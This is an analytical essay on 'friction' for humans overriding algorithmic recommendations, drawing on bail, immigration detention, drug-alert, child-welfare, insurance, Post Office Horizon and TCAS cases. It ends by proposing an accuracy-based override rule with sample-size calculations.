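In an invented example of Albright's model, a judge counts jailing someone as a harm of 2, and half of those given money bail can't pay and are jailed. Money bail then has an average harm of 1. If someone released without money bail commits a crime, the judge faces criticism that he counts as a harm of 10. He will therefore demand money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%, since 10% of 10 is 1. If the recommendation halves the criticism to 5, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct is now released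 without money bail, although the judge's opinion of him hasn't changed.

McLaughlin and Spiess add a penalty for mistaken overrides, while Albright's model reduces the penalty for mistakes that follow the recommendation. Both changes make overriding riskier relative to following the recommendation, even if the form on the screen is unchanged and nobody has made a threat.

Albright mentions examples in both directions. Judges in New York have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and part of the criticism was that the bail hadn't matched his risk assessment.

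The Kentucky data are consistent with this account, but also with others. If recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, they should have had little effect, since most judges already knew the risk levels. Blame would explain the larger effect, but so would a willingness to obey the legislature or the fact that accepting the default required no explanation. All three would make judges more lenient toward low- and moderate-risk defendants, and the data record only the judges' decisions, not their reasons.

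### What mock jurors think of overruling an AI

Experiments with mock jurors test the account more directly because researchers can vary the AI's advice while keeping the human's mistake the same. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by radiology professor Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The versions differed in whether an AI had also read the scan and, if so, whether it had found the problem.

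Participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. In that scenario, 72.9% judged against the radiologist, according to AZmed, which develops AI for radiology. Bernstein concluded that missing something an AI correctly found could be legally worse than missing it without AI.

The radiologist got little protection from blame when the AI had missed the problem too, according to a summary by the podcast *Code & Cure*. So the experiment supports the idea that people are blamed more for rejecting good advice, but gives much less support to the idea that bad advice excuses those who follow it. Albright's explanation of Kentucky depends on the second idea. That explanation could still be right, because a judge who follows a statute has a better excuse than a radiologist who agrees with software.

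2 Minute Medicine reports that participants were less likely to side with the patient when they were told how often the AI was wrong. They saw its false discovery rate, the share of its warnings that are false alarms, and its false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that miss something. A juror who knows that most of an AI's warnings are false alarms can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss one. A hospital that publishes these rates might make justified overrides less risky for its doctors without changing the AI's interface.

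How the radiologist worked also mattered. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a missed brain bleed that left a patient with permanent brain damage. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, but only 53% thought so when the radiologist reviewed it twice, even though the radiologist gave the same wrong answer.

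This suggests that friction may not always discourage overrides. A rule that doctors must look again before overruling the AI would take more of their time, but it would also give them a better defence if they turned out to be wrong. A doctor who worries more about being sued than about losing five minutes might override more often under such a rule. None of the participants in these experiments were practising radiologists deciding what to report, so we can't tell from them which effect would be larger.

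They also cover only cases where the radiologist missed something, not cases where the radiologist accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for more tests. If radiologists learn that jurors punish them for missing what the AI found, their safest response is to accept every warning. That would prevent some missed diagnoses, but it would also send more healthy patients for tests they don't need.

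### When a tool stopped recommending release

ICE moved its default in the opposite direction from Kentucky. Its officers decide whether to detain or release immigrants, using software that assesses how likely each person is to flee or pose a danger. Until June 2017, the software could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. It then stopped recommending release for anyone.

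*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The drop was immediate, so a gradual shift in who was being arrested is unlikely to explain it.

Officers could still release people, but they now had to override the software by hand, according to the NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York. Hausman reports that officers had almost never overridden a recommendation to detain before the change and did so only slightly more often afterwards, even though the software now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. When officers did order a release against the software's recommendation, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

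To get this result, ICE only needed the software to recommend detention for more people. It didn't have to make each override harder, because its officers were already very unwilling to reject a recommendation to detain. By contrast, when the software still recommended release, they overrode that recommendation well over half the time. Fear of blame could explain this difference, or the officers may just have favoured detention.

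Kentucky's judges were harder to influence than ICE officers. Hausman suggests this is partly because judges are independent while officers answer to supervisors. A judge can also cite "flight risk" without being questioned further, but an officer's supervisor can reverse a release. The same formal requirement can therefore be a much larger obstacle in one institution than in another.

It is hard to say which part of ICE's change reduced releases. Along with removing the recommendation to release, the agency raised the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Officers may have responded to any of these, and Hausman can't measure how much the scores and the recommendations each contributed. ICE also made the changes under an administration that wanted more detention, and officers presumably knew that.

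### Drug alerts with and without tiers

Hospitals have changed both how hard alerts are to override and how many appear. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston built its own prescribing software, which sorted drug interactions into three tiers. Doctors couldn't order the most dangerous drug pairs. For the middle tier, they saw an alert that interrupted the order and were prompted for a reason if they went ahead. For the lowest tier, they saw only a notice.

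Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts with this tiered design, compared with 34% with an untiered one, where every alert interrupted them and prompted them for a reason. The 100% was inevitable because the tiered design made these alerts hard stops, which doctors could not override.

The middle tier is more informative because the alert interrupted doctors and required a reason in both designs. Doctors accepted 29% of those alerts with tiers and 10% without, so a stricter requirement can't explain the increase. More likely, doctors took interruptions more seriously when only interactions that mattered triggered them.

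The Brigham later made the reverse change. On 31 May 2015 it switched to Epic's commercial record system, which used a much longer list of interactions from an outside supplier. The hospital's version had no hard stops and no quiet notices. It held all the alerts until the doctor signed the orders, then let the doctor dismiss them all with one click. Doctors no longer had to give a reason for overriding an alert.

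| Outpatient alerts at the Brigham | Last six months of the old system | First six months of the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting interaction alerts per 100 orders | about 2 | about 11 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 8.4% |
| Medium-severity alerts accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% |
| Ciprofloxacin (an antibiotic) with tizanidine (a muscle relaxant) | 100% accepted | 21.6% accepted |
| Citalopram (an antidepressant) with omeprazole (a stomach drug) | 29.6% accepted | 8.9% accepted |

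The number of interrupting alerts rose about sixfold. Many of the new ones were probably trivial, which would lower the acceptance rate even if doctors behaved as before. But acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs, as the last two rows show, so doctors must have been treating identical warnings differently.

Alert fatigue could explain some of this, and in March 2016 the hospital tested the idea by switching off the least severe tier. Interaction alerts fell by half. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of medium ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. These increases were small compared with the earlier drop. Doctors still saw nearly three times as many of these alerts as under the old system, and they may have stopped trusting them by then.

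Most of the drop probably happened because alerts had become easier to dismiss and looked more alike. For the most severe pairs, losing the hard stop is enough to explain it. For the medium tier, doctors no longer had to give a reason or respond to each warning separately. They also saw the warning later, when they had already filled in the order and might not want to start again. These changes all happened on one weekend, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

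Another hospital, Johns Hopkins Bayview in Baltimore, changed only the number of alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes how the hospital stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity in January 2014. The share of orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of alerts that doctors accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

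Removing the intermediate warnings may have raised the acceptance rate without reducing alert fatigue. For orders that set off a single alert, acceptance of interaction warnings rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. The hospital couldn't separate severe from intermediate warnings in the earlier records. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of the severe warnings and about 1.5% of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same rise without anyone paying more attention. Less fatigue should also have led doctors to accept more warnings of other kinds, but acceptance of duplicate-drug warnings stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

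### Whether decisions got better

All of these changes altered what people did, at least for a while, but none was shown to reduce errors. Albright measured whether judges demanded money bail, but not whether the extra people released came back to court. Hausman measured whether officers released people. The two hospitals measured whether doctors accepted alerts, but not how many patients came to harm.

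The strongest evidence of an effect on errors comes from the Brigham's hard stop. A panel of experts had decided that doctors should never combine some of the drug pairs in its top tier. If the panel was right, many of the prescriptions that went through after the hospital lost its hard stop were mistakes. But an override didn't always mean the patient took both drugs, since some doctors may have dismissed the warning and then paused the other medicine.

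Some evidence also suggests that people follow a recommendation when it is plainly wrong. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines. Officials sometimes made arithmetic mistakes when working out the recommended sentence, and the actual sentences moved up or down with the mistakes. Making such a recommendation harder to reject would presumably have increased the effect of those mistakes.

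The most encouraging result comes from a rule that didn't involve algorithms. New York's police department began requiring officers to write more about each street stop. Hausman cites a study by Mummolo, which found that officers then made fewer stops and that their searches turned up contraband more often. The requirement seems to have deterred mainly the weaker stops, and a hospital that made doctors explain their overrides would hope for a similar effect.

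A better success rate doesn't mean the police made fewer mistakes overall, though. Suppose officers searched 1,000 people before the change and found contraband on 50, then searched 500 afterward and found it on 40. Their success rate would rise from 5% to 8%, and they would search 490 fewer innocent people, but they would also catch 10 fewer people carrying contraband. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to search an innocent person compared with missing someone who is carrying contraband.

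## Case reports of what happens when the system is wrong

Before-and-after figures can show that people overrode a system less often, but they rarely show what happened after a particular wrong answer. Case reports can follow a mistake until somebody notices it, and can show what people needed to correct the system and whether friction stopped them. They can't show how common such mistakes are, because nobody writes up the cases where the software was right.

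### A child-welfare score built on missing data

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. For most calls, the worker can investigate or not, whatever the score. But if any child scores 18 or more for removal from home, the call is a "mandatory screen-in", and the burden of proof falls on a worker who wants to close it without an investigation, because that requires a supervisor's approval.

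Some of the scores were wrong because database queries were returning zeros in place of real values, so a family with a long record could look as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw up to December 2017 with the scores they should have seen. Most were the same or close, but some errors were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

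Workers investigated 66% of all calls with the label and 57% of the calls that had it by mistake. They therefore overrode wrong labels more often than labels in general, but they still investigated most of the mislabeled calls. They might have investigated some of those families without the label, since they investigated about 45% of all calls.

Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since the county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

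This difference may exist because it is harder to tell that a family is safer than its score suggests than to tell that it is more dangerous. The need for approval doesn't seem to explain it. Adding an investigation needed no approval, and skipping one needed a supervisor's approval only in the highest band of scores, yet that was the only band where workers clearly corrected overestimates. Below the mandatory level, they could freely close calls but showed little sign of noticing when scores were too high.

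De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still open the county's own records, which showed the correct history. The workers had also made these decisions for years without a score. Someone hired after 2016 might not have known what to look for.

The paper says that the fault was discovered some time after the launch, but not who found it. It suggests that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score, which implies that they hadn't. They seem to have been rejecting wrong scores one at a time without realising that the errors had a common cause.

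We can't tell how many mistakes went uncorrected because of the supervisor rule, since the county never ran the faulty software without it. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so some families whose scores were labeled "wrong" did need a visit. The researchers recalculated the scores later, when the records could include facts learned after the call, such as a different suspected abuser. That might make the workers look more perceptive than they were, although the researchers think such changes had less effect than the zeros.

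### The dispute over nH Predict

The Allegheny rule was written into the software, where anyone could see it, while the alleged obstacle to disagreeing with nH Predict was how a company managed its staff.

UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many older Americans receive government-funded health insurance. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, the insurer decides how long to keep paying. UnitedHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to project how many days of care a patient will need. The tool came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for over $1 billion.

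The health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued the company. Their complaint, which cites STAT, alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections, whether or not patients needed more care. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* also reports an allegation that denials left plaintiffs paying up to $70,000 themselves.

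If these reports are right, an employee was allowed to override the tool but had almost no room to do so. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average across many patients, an employee could still give one patient 14 extra days, but only by taking 14 days from others. This obstacle would have been in the employee's performance review, so inspecting the software would not have revealed it.

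The courts have ruled on procedure but not on whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim.

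In February 2026 UnitedHealth filed a 50-page brief opposing the families' requests for documents. On 9 March a magistrate judge granted six of the seven categories of request in full or in part, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that the order covers records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that the order does not decide the merits of the case.

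In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. The defence relies on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The families objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). UnitedHealth filed its latest reply to the complaint, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), on 4 September. These rulings do not settle whether the projections were wrong, whether staff were punished for departing from them, or whether patients lost care they needed.

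Journalists and bereaved families made the allegations public. A company's own data could easily miss this kind of error, because a projected length of stay can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose the software projects 17 days for a patient who needs 25. The insurer stops paying on day 17, the family can't afford to continue, and the patient goes home. The recorded stay then matches the projection exactly. If staff had been free to extend the stay, the record would have shown an error of eight days. Nothing made public so far shows that this happened with nH Predict, but it is a risk with any tool whose users have to stay close to its forecasts.

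### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English law provides an example where the burden of proof is a legal one and the computer system's errors are beyond dispute. Subpostmasters, who run local Post Office branches, had to use Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often treated the subpostmaster as a thief. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette.

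Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer's output as evidence in a criminal trial first had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this test, and the Post Office supported the change. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

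On paper, this is a light burden, because the defendant only has to raise a doubt, not prove a fault. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence needed to raise that doubt, and a subpostmaster could see little beyond the branch's own figures. In Allegheny, a hotline worker who distrusted a score could look up the family's history, though closing the case might require a supervisor's approval. In both cases, whether people could check the machine's answer probably mattered more than how demanding the rule sounded.

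In 2018, subpostmasters were suing the Post Office together in the High Court. Their civil case exposed Horizon's errors, proving that the system had caused phantom losses, Computer Weekly reports. Until then, each conviction that the presumption helped to produce could have looked like further evidence that Horizon was good at catching thieves, which made the presumption look safe.

The old test might not have saved the subpostmasters, because a prosecutor could have met it by calling a witness who sincerely believed that Horizon worked. The Post Office's conduct was also a large part of the problem, and a fairer burden of proof is of limited use if the side with the evidence hides it. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew.

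Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025. It suggested that reform should cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. In March 2026, members of the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption. Courts would still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. This would have kept costs down in routine cases and put the burden of proof on the party relying on the computer evidence once somebody raised a serious objection.

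According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after the government offered to act through court procedure rules instead. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said that approach would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence against them.

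The objection to going further is that so much evidence now comes from computers that requiring proof in every case that the computer had worked could delay a great many trials. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, recorded its discussion of these "potentially severe consequences" in its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot responded to this kind of worry in the March debate by citing a letter from the minister. According to the letter, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output. He observed that criminal justice in those countries has not ground to a halt.

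In May, the committee approved draft rules on computer evidence and hearsay for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The next set of amendments did not include the drafts. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, leaves the part on hearsay unchanged.

A dispute over Capture, an older Post Office system, is heading to the Court of Appeal. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that Capture relied on floppy disks and a faulty program, and that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal.

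### Why pilots obey the machine over the controller

The strongest case for deferring to a machine comes from a collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if two are about to collide, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

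About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, while the cargo crew followed TCAS. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

At the time, it wasn't clear who had the burden of proof. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Russian airline's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS. Two Japanese airliners had already nearly collided in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of TCAS, and about 100 people were hurt in the violent manoeuvres.

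In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the plane. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the one TCAS gives. The controller must not try to change the plane's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The rule is nearly absolute, with an exception for emergencies that the pilot can judge from the cockpit.

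The rule is sensible for several reasons. TCAS updates about once a second, while a controller's radar takes several seconds. There is no time for a second opinion. Above all, the two planes' instructions only work as a pair. The cargo crew followed their instruction and still died because the other crew didn't follow theirs. By contrast, a doctor who overrides a drug alert doesn't make the next patient's alert dangerous to follow.

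The controller was alone, covering two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone lines. He didn't know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. He therefore disagreed with the machine without any of the private knowledge that can make an override worthwhile.

One accident in which the machine was right can't show how often it is right. TCAS was designed to reverse its instructions if another plane moved the wrong way, but it didn't do so at Überlingen, and engineers improved this function in a later version. They could work on the problem because flight recorders and radar preserve what happened whether or not the pilots obeyed. Aviation can therefore discourage overrides and still detect the software's mistakes. Most hospitals and courts have no equivalent records, so there an override is often the only sign that something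 went wrong.

### What disappears when people stop overriding

Many organisations don't have an independent record of the right answer for most cases, so they can easily treat the final decision as correct when they measure an AI's accuracy. The AI's mistake then counts as an error only if somebody overrides it.

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100. When overriding is easy, doctors correct 60 of those mistakes and wrongly reject 30 right answers. The table compares this with two possible outcomes of a stricter rule.

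| Per 1,000 cases | Easy overrides | Strict rule, mostly good overrides lost | Strict rule, mostly bad overrides lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes corrected | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong final decisions | 70 | 90 | 55 |
| AI mistakes left standing | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| AI accuracy, judged by final decisions | 91% | 97% | 94.5% |

The AI is right 90% of the time in every column, but it looks better than before under both strict rules, even the rule that raises errors from 70 to 90. A hospital that made overriding harder whenever the AI's score improved could then tighten the rule again, which would raise the score further.

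The last column is more awkward because the strict rule reduces wrong decisions there from 70 to 55. But ten more of the AI's own mistakes are recorded as right answers, and if the hospital trains the next model on those records, it will teach that model to repeat them. Friction can therefore reduce errors this year and still make the system harder to improve.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, argue that hospitals should treat doctors' overrides of software recommendations as training data. Language-model developers already train on people's choices between two answers, and a doctor who replaces a recommendation makes a similar choice. The doctor is an expert, though, and the patient's later health is some evidence of who was right. A partial change can be especially useful. If the software suggests 10 mg of a drug and the doctor orders 5 mg, the record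 shows that the drug was probably right and the dose too high.

The difficulty is that people override for different reasons, and each calls for a different response. Singh and colleagues distinguish five:

- The doctor knows something that isn't in the record, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine. The system needs that information.
- The doctor has the same facts and disagrees. This is the direct evidence that the recommendation may be wrong.
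- The doctor agrees but has no time today. The system should learn nothing from this.
- A clinic rule requires something else. The system needs to know the rule.
- The doctor lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. The doctor needs help, and the recommendation may be fine.

Nobody labels overrides this way in practice, so the system has to infer the reason from patterns. A written reason could help, if doctors gave a real one instead of clicking "other". Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking about them, so her agreement contains almost no information. A rule that merely discourages overrides makes the reasons harder to infer, because it wears careful doctors down until their records look like hers.

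### Learning from overrides that are wrong

A system that learned from every override would also learn people's mistakes. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, reviewers faulted nearly all of the doctors' overrides of alerts about failing kidneys. Software trained on those overrides would stop giving the doctors those warnings.

Singh and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which 35 of 50 clinicians refuse to start a guideline-recommended heart-failure drug because they have never done so and would rather refer the patient to a cardiologist. A simple learning system would reject the drug by 35 votes to 15. Singh and colleagues propose giving more weight to clinicians skilled in that area. If the 15 who accept the drug are the skilled ones and each counts three times, the vote becomes 45 to 35 in its favour.

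In their model, the chance that a clinician prefers another action to the recommended one is

P = σ(β × [R(other action) − R(recommended action)]),

where R is the true value of each action, β increases with the clinician's skill, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the recommended drug is worth one unit more than a referral. A clinician with a β of 2 would then override it 12% of the time, and one with a β of 0.6 would do so 35% of the time.

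But the formula doesn't quite fit the example. When the recommendation is the better choice, P is always below 50%, no matter how unskilled the clinician is. In the paper's hypothetical example, though, early-career nurse practitioners override the recommendation for this drug 80% of the time. The formula treats lack of skill as random error, but people who avoid an unfamiliar treatment all err in the same direction. Giving them less weight reduces the problem, but the right weight is a guess.

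Estimating skill is riskier still, because the system rates clinicians partly by how well its current idea of the right answer predicts what they do. A doctor who keeps overriding the system because of a real fault could therefore be rated as less skilled and given less say. This would shift the burden of proof onto the dissenter without anyone deciding that it should. Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is circular and propose checking the trained system against patients' outcomes, rejecting it if the actions it prefers are associated with worse health. But sicker patients may get different treatment to begin with, so the check needs careful statistics, and patients who change insurer or get care elsewhere may drop out of the data. The framework grew out of work in a live clinical service, but its predictions are still being tested.

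Even free and well-judged overrides can't reveal one kind of error. Suppose an organisation has trained its doctors to refer fewer patients to cardiologists. They override the software's suggestions to refer, so it learns to make fewer. The few patients who need a cardiologist no longer trigger a suggestion, and when they get worse, nothing in the records connects this to a missing referral. Singh and colleagues call this the "no-self-correction problem". Because doctors can't override suggestions that the software has stopped making, override rates would be low and the system would seem to have settled down.

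## Tying the override requirement to measured accuracy

A hospital could make its software harder to override only where the software is usually right. But measured accuracy, the obvious guide to where that is, can be almost meaningless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people go on to reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. A tool can also predict well but no better than judges do. Even one that predicts better than judges may not improve their decisions, for instance because they ignore it.

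An override rule should use accuracy on disagreements instead. The hospital also has to keep measuring it after the rule takes effect, when doctors have a new reason to agree with the software.

### A rule in six steps

1. The doctor records her own answer before the AI's appears. Once she has seen the AI's, she records whether she still prefers her own.
2. Specialists judge a random sample of the disagreements, without knowing which answer is the AI's. If a biopsy or a later test settles the question, the hospital uses that instead.
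3. The hospital works out how often the AI was right, separately for each type of case.
4. It sets the friction from the low end of the plausible range for that figure. If even the low end is above the break-even point, an override takes a written reason or a colleague's agreement. Otherwise it takes one click.
5. It measures again whenever the model changes.
6. An emergency exit lets any doctor override immediately and explain later.

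Doctors have to record their preference both before and after seeing the AI's answer, because friction affects only those who still want to override it afterwards. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right in about 62% of the initial disagreements. After seeing its advice, people still disagreed with it in about 24 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in only about 57% of those.

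The specialists should also note what caused each disagreement. Kempt and colleagues imagine a physician and a diagnostic system that disagree about three breast-cancer patients. The physician has recorded one patient's earlier treatment incorrectly, the system has misread another's images, and in the third case both have reached defensible conclusions. A hospital can directly fix a fault in how the system reads images. After the repair, past disputes caused by the fault no longer show how often the AI is right.

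The earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases shows how to apply the cautious bound. In familiar cases, the AI was right in 171 of 207 disagreements, or 83%, with a plausible range of roughly 77% to 87%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the break-even point is 50%. Even the low end of the range is above that, so friction is justified. In unfamiliar cases, the AI was right in 9 of 53 disagreements, with a range of roughly 9% to 29%, so overriding should stay easy. If wrongly deferring to the AI is nine times as bad as wrongly overriding it, as in the earlier example, the break-even point rises to 90%, and friction isn't justified even in familiar cases.

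Using the low end means that people can override a new system freely until its measured accuracy justifies a stricter requirement. The rule researchers proposed in the Wisconsin bail study was similarly cautious.

Doctors need an emergency exemption from the override requirement because the AI's estimated accuracy is an average and may not hold for a particular patient. A patient in Pennsylvania waited three days for an antibiotic where there was no such exemption. Doctors may start using the exemption routinely, so the hospital should track how often they use it. A sudden rise in its use for one type of case could mean that doctors are skipping the requirement without good reason, or that the AI has started failing in those cases.

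### How many disagreements the hospital has to judge

The number depends mostly on how close the contest is. If the AI's true success rate on disagreements is p, then telling it apart from an even 50% takes about

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

judged disagreements. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two sides are really equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The last column assumes that doctor and AI disagree in 26% of cases, as in the example.

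| AI's true success rate on disagreements | Judged disagreements needed | Total cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | about 180 |
| 60% | 194 | about 750 |
| 55% | 783 | about 3,000 |

A busy department could manage 194 disputes, which would take specialists about 49 hours at 15 minutes each. But the hospital may need more. In the live disputes in Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right 57% of the time. At that rate, the hospital would need about 400 disputes, from more than 1,600 cases. Specialists' mistakes also increase the number needed. If they pick the wrong side 10% of the time at random, a true rate of 60% looks like 58%, and the hospital would need about 304 disputes instead of 194.

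Splitting cases by type raises the number of cases needed much more. With ten equally common types, the hospital needs 194 disagreements in each, or about 7,500 cases in all. Even if the AI and the doctors were equally accurate on every type, testing ten types would give a 40% chance that at least one looked different by luck. Guarding against this raises the requirement to about 330 disagreements per type, or about 12,700 cases in all. To test a type that makes up 1% of cases, the hospital would need about 75,000 cases in all, even without that correction.

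It is therefore better to start with a few broad types where the answer is likely to be lopsided. At Nanji's hospital, nearly all overrides of kidney alerts were wrong, while nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were right. Finer rules may add little. In Tan and colleagues' peer-review data, the best choice of aspects for human review was the same for every paper. Rules that adapted to the AI's scores did help in a simulation where papers fell into distinct groups, so the value of finer types depends on whether such groups exist.

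### What happens when the model changes

A department with 250 cases a month would need three months to collect the 750 cases for one overall accuracy estimate, and two and a half years to collect the 7,500 for separate estimates on ten types of case. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, the department can keep the overall estimate up to date, but it can't finish the separate estimates before the model is replaced.

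An old accuracy estimate can be wrong in either direction. A better model may justify more friction for overrides, or it may have improved only on cases where the doctor already agreed with it. The right amount of human involvement also depends on its cost. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tested learned policies for deciding when to involve a human, and repeated the tests with AI advice that was right only about 70% or 60% of the time. At 60%, the policies used a lot of human input when it was free and did better than the AI alone. They used less as it became more expensive. One method stopped using it entirely, while another kept it for selected cases.

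The hospital can still use last year's cases, because doctors recorded their first answers without seeing the AI's. It can run the new model on those cases and count the disagreements the same day. In some of these disagreements, the old model will have agreed with the doctor. Specialists will have judged few such cases, so the hospital will need some new judgements. The doctors may also have changed, perhaps by learning from the old model or by paying less attention. Until the new estimate is ready, the cautious choice is to go back to easy overrides.

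### Friction by case, by confidence or by person

When the difficulty of overriding the AI depends on the type of case, everyone can know the rule in advance. The main fairness problem is that nobody has measured the AI's accuracy on rare conditions. Under the cautious rule, doctors can easily override the AI for patients with these conditions, which is safe if the AI is inaccurate but leaves the patients with more human errors if it is accurate. People can also game the categories. A doctor who dislikes writing reasons can enter a diagnosis that makes overriding easier, and a supplier can propose categories that make its product look good.

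The AI's stated confidence is available immediately for every case, so it could help separate strong answers from weak ones within a type. But it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of criminal-justice tools report calibration.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure overstates how likely the AI is to be right when a doctor disagrees, because her disagreement is evidence that it is wrong. Take a doctor who is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and whose errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is 95% confident and she disagrees, the AI is right 83% of the time. If it is 80% confident, the two are equally likely to be right, and if it is 60% confident, the AI is right only 27% of the time. Friction based on the AI's confidence should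 therefore start well above 80% for this doctor. Such friction would also reward suppliers for overconfident models, since higher stated confidence would reduce overrides and make the product seem more trusted, so the hospital would have to check calibration on disputed cases itself.

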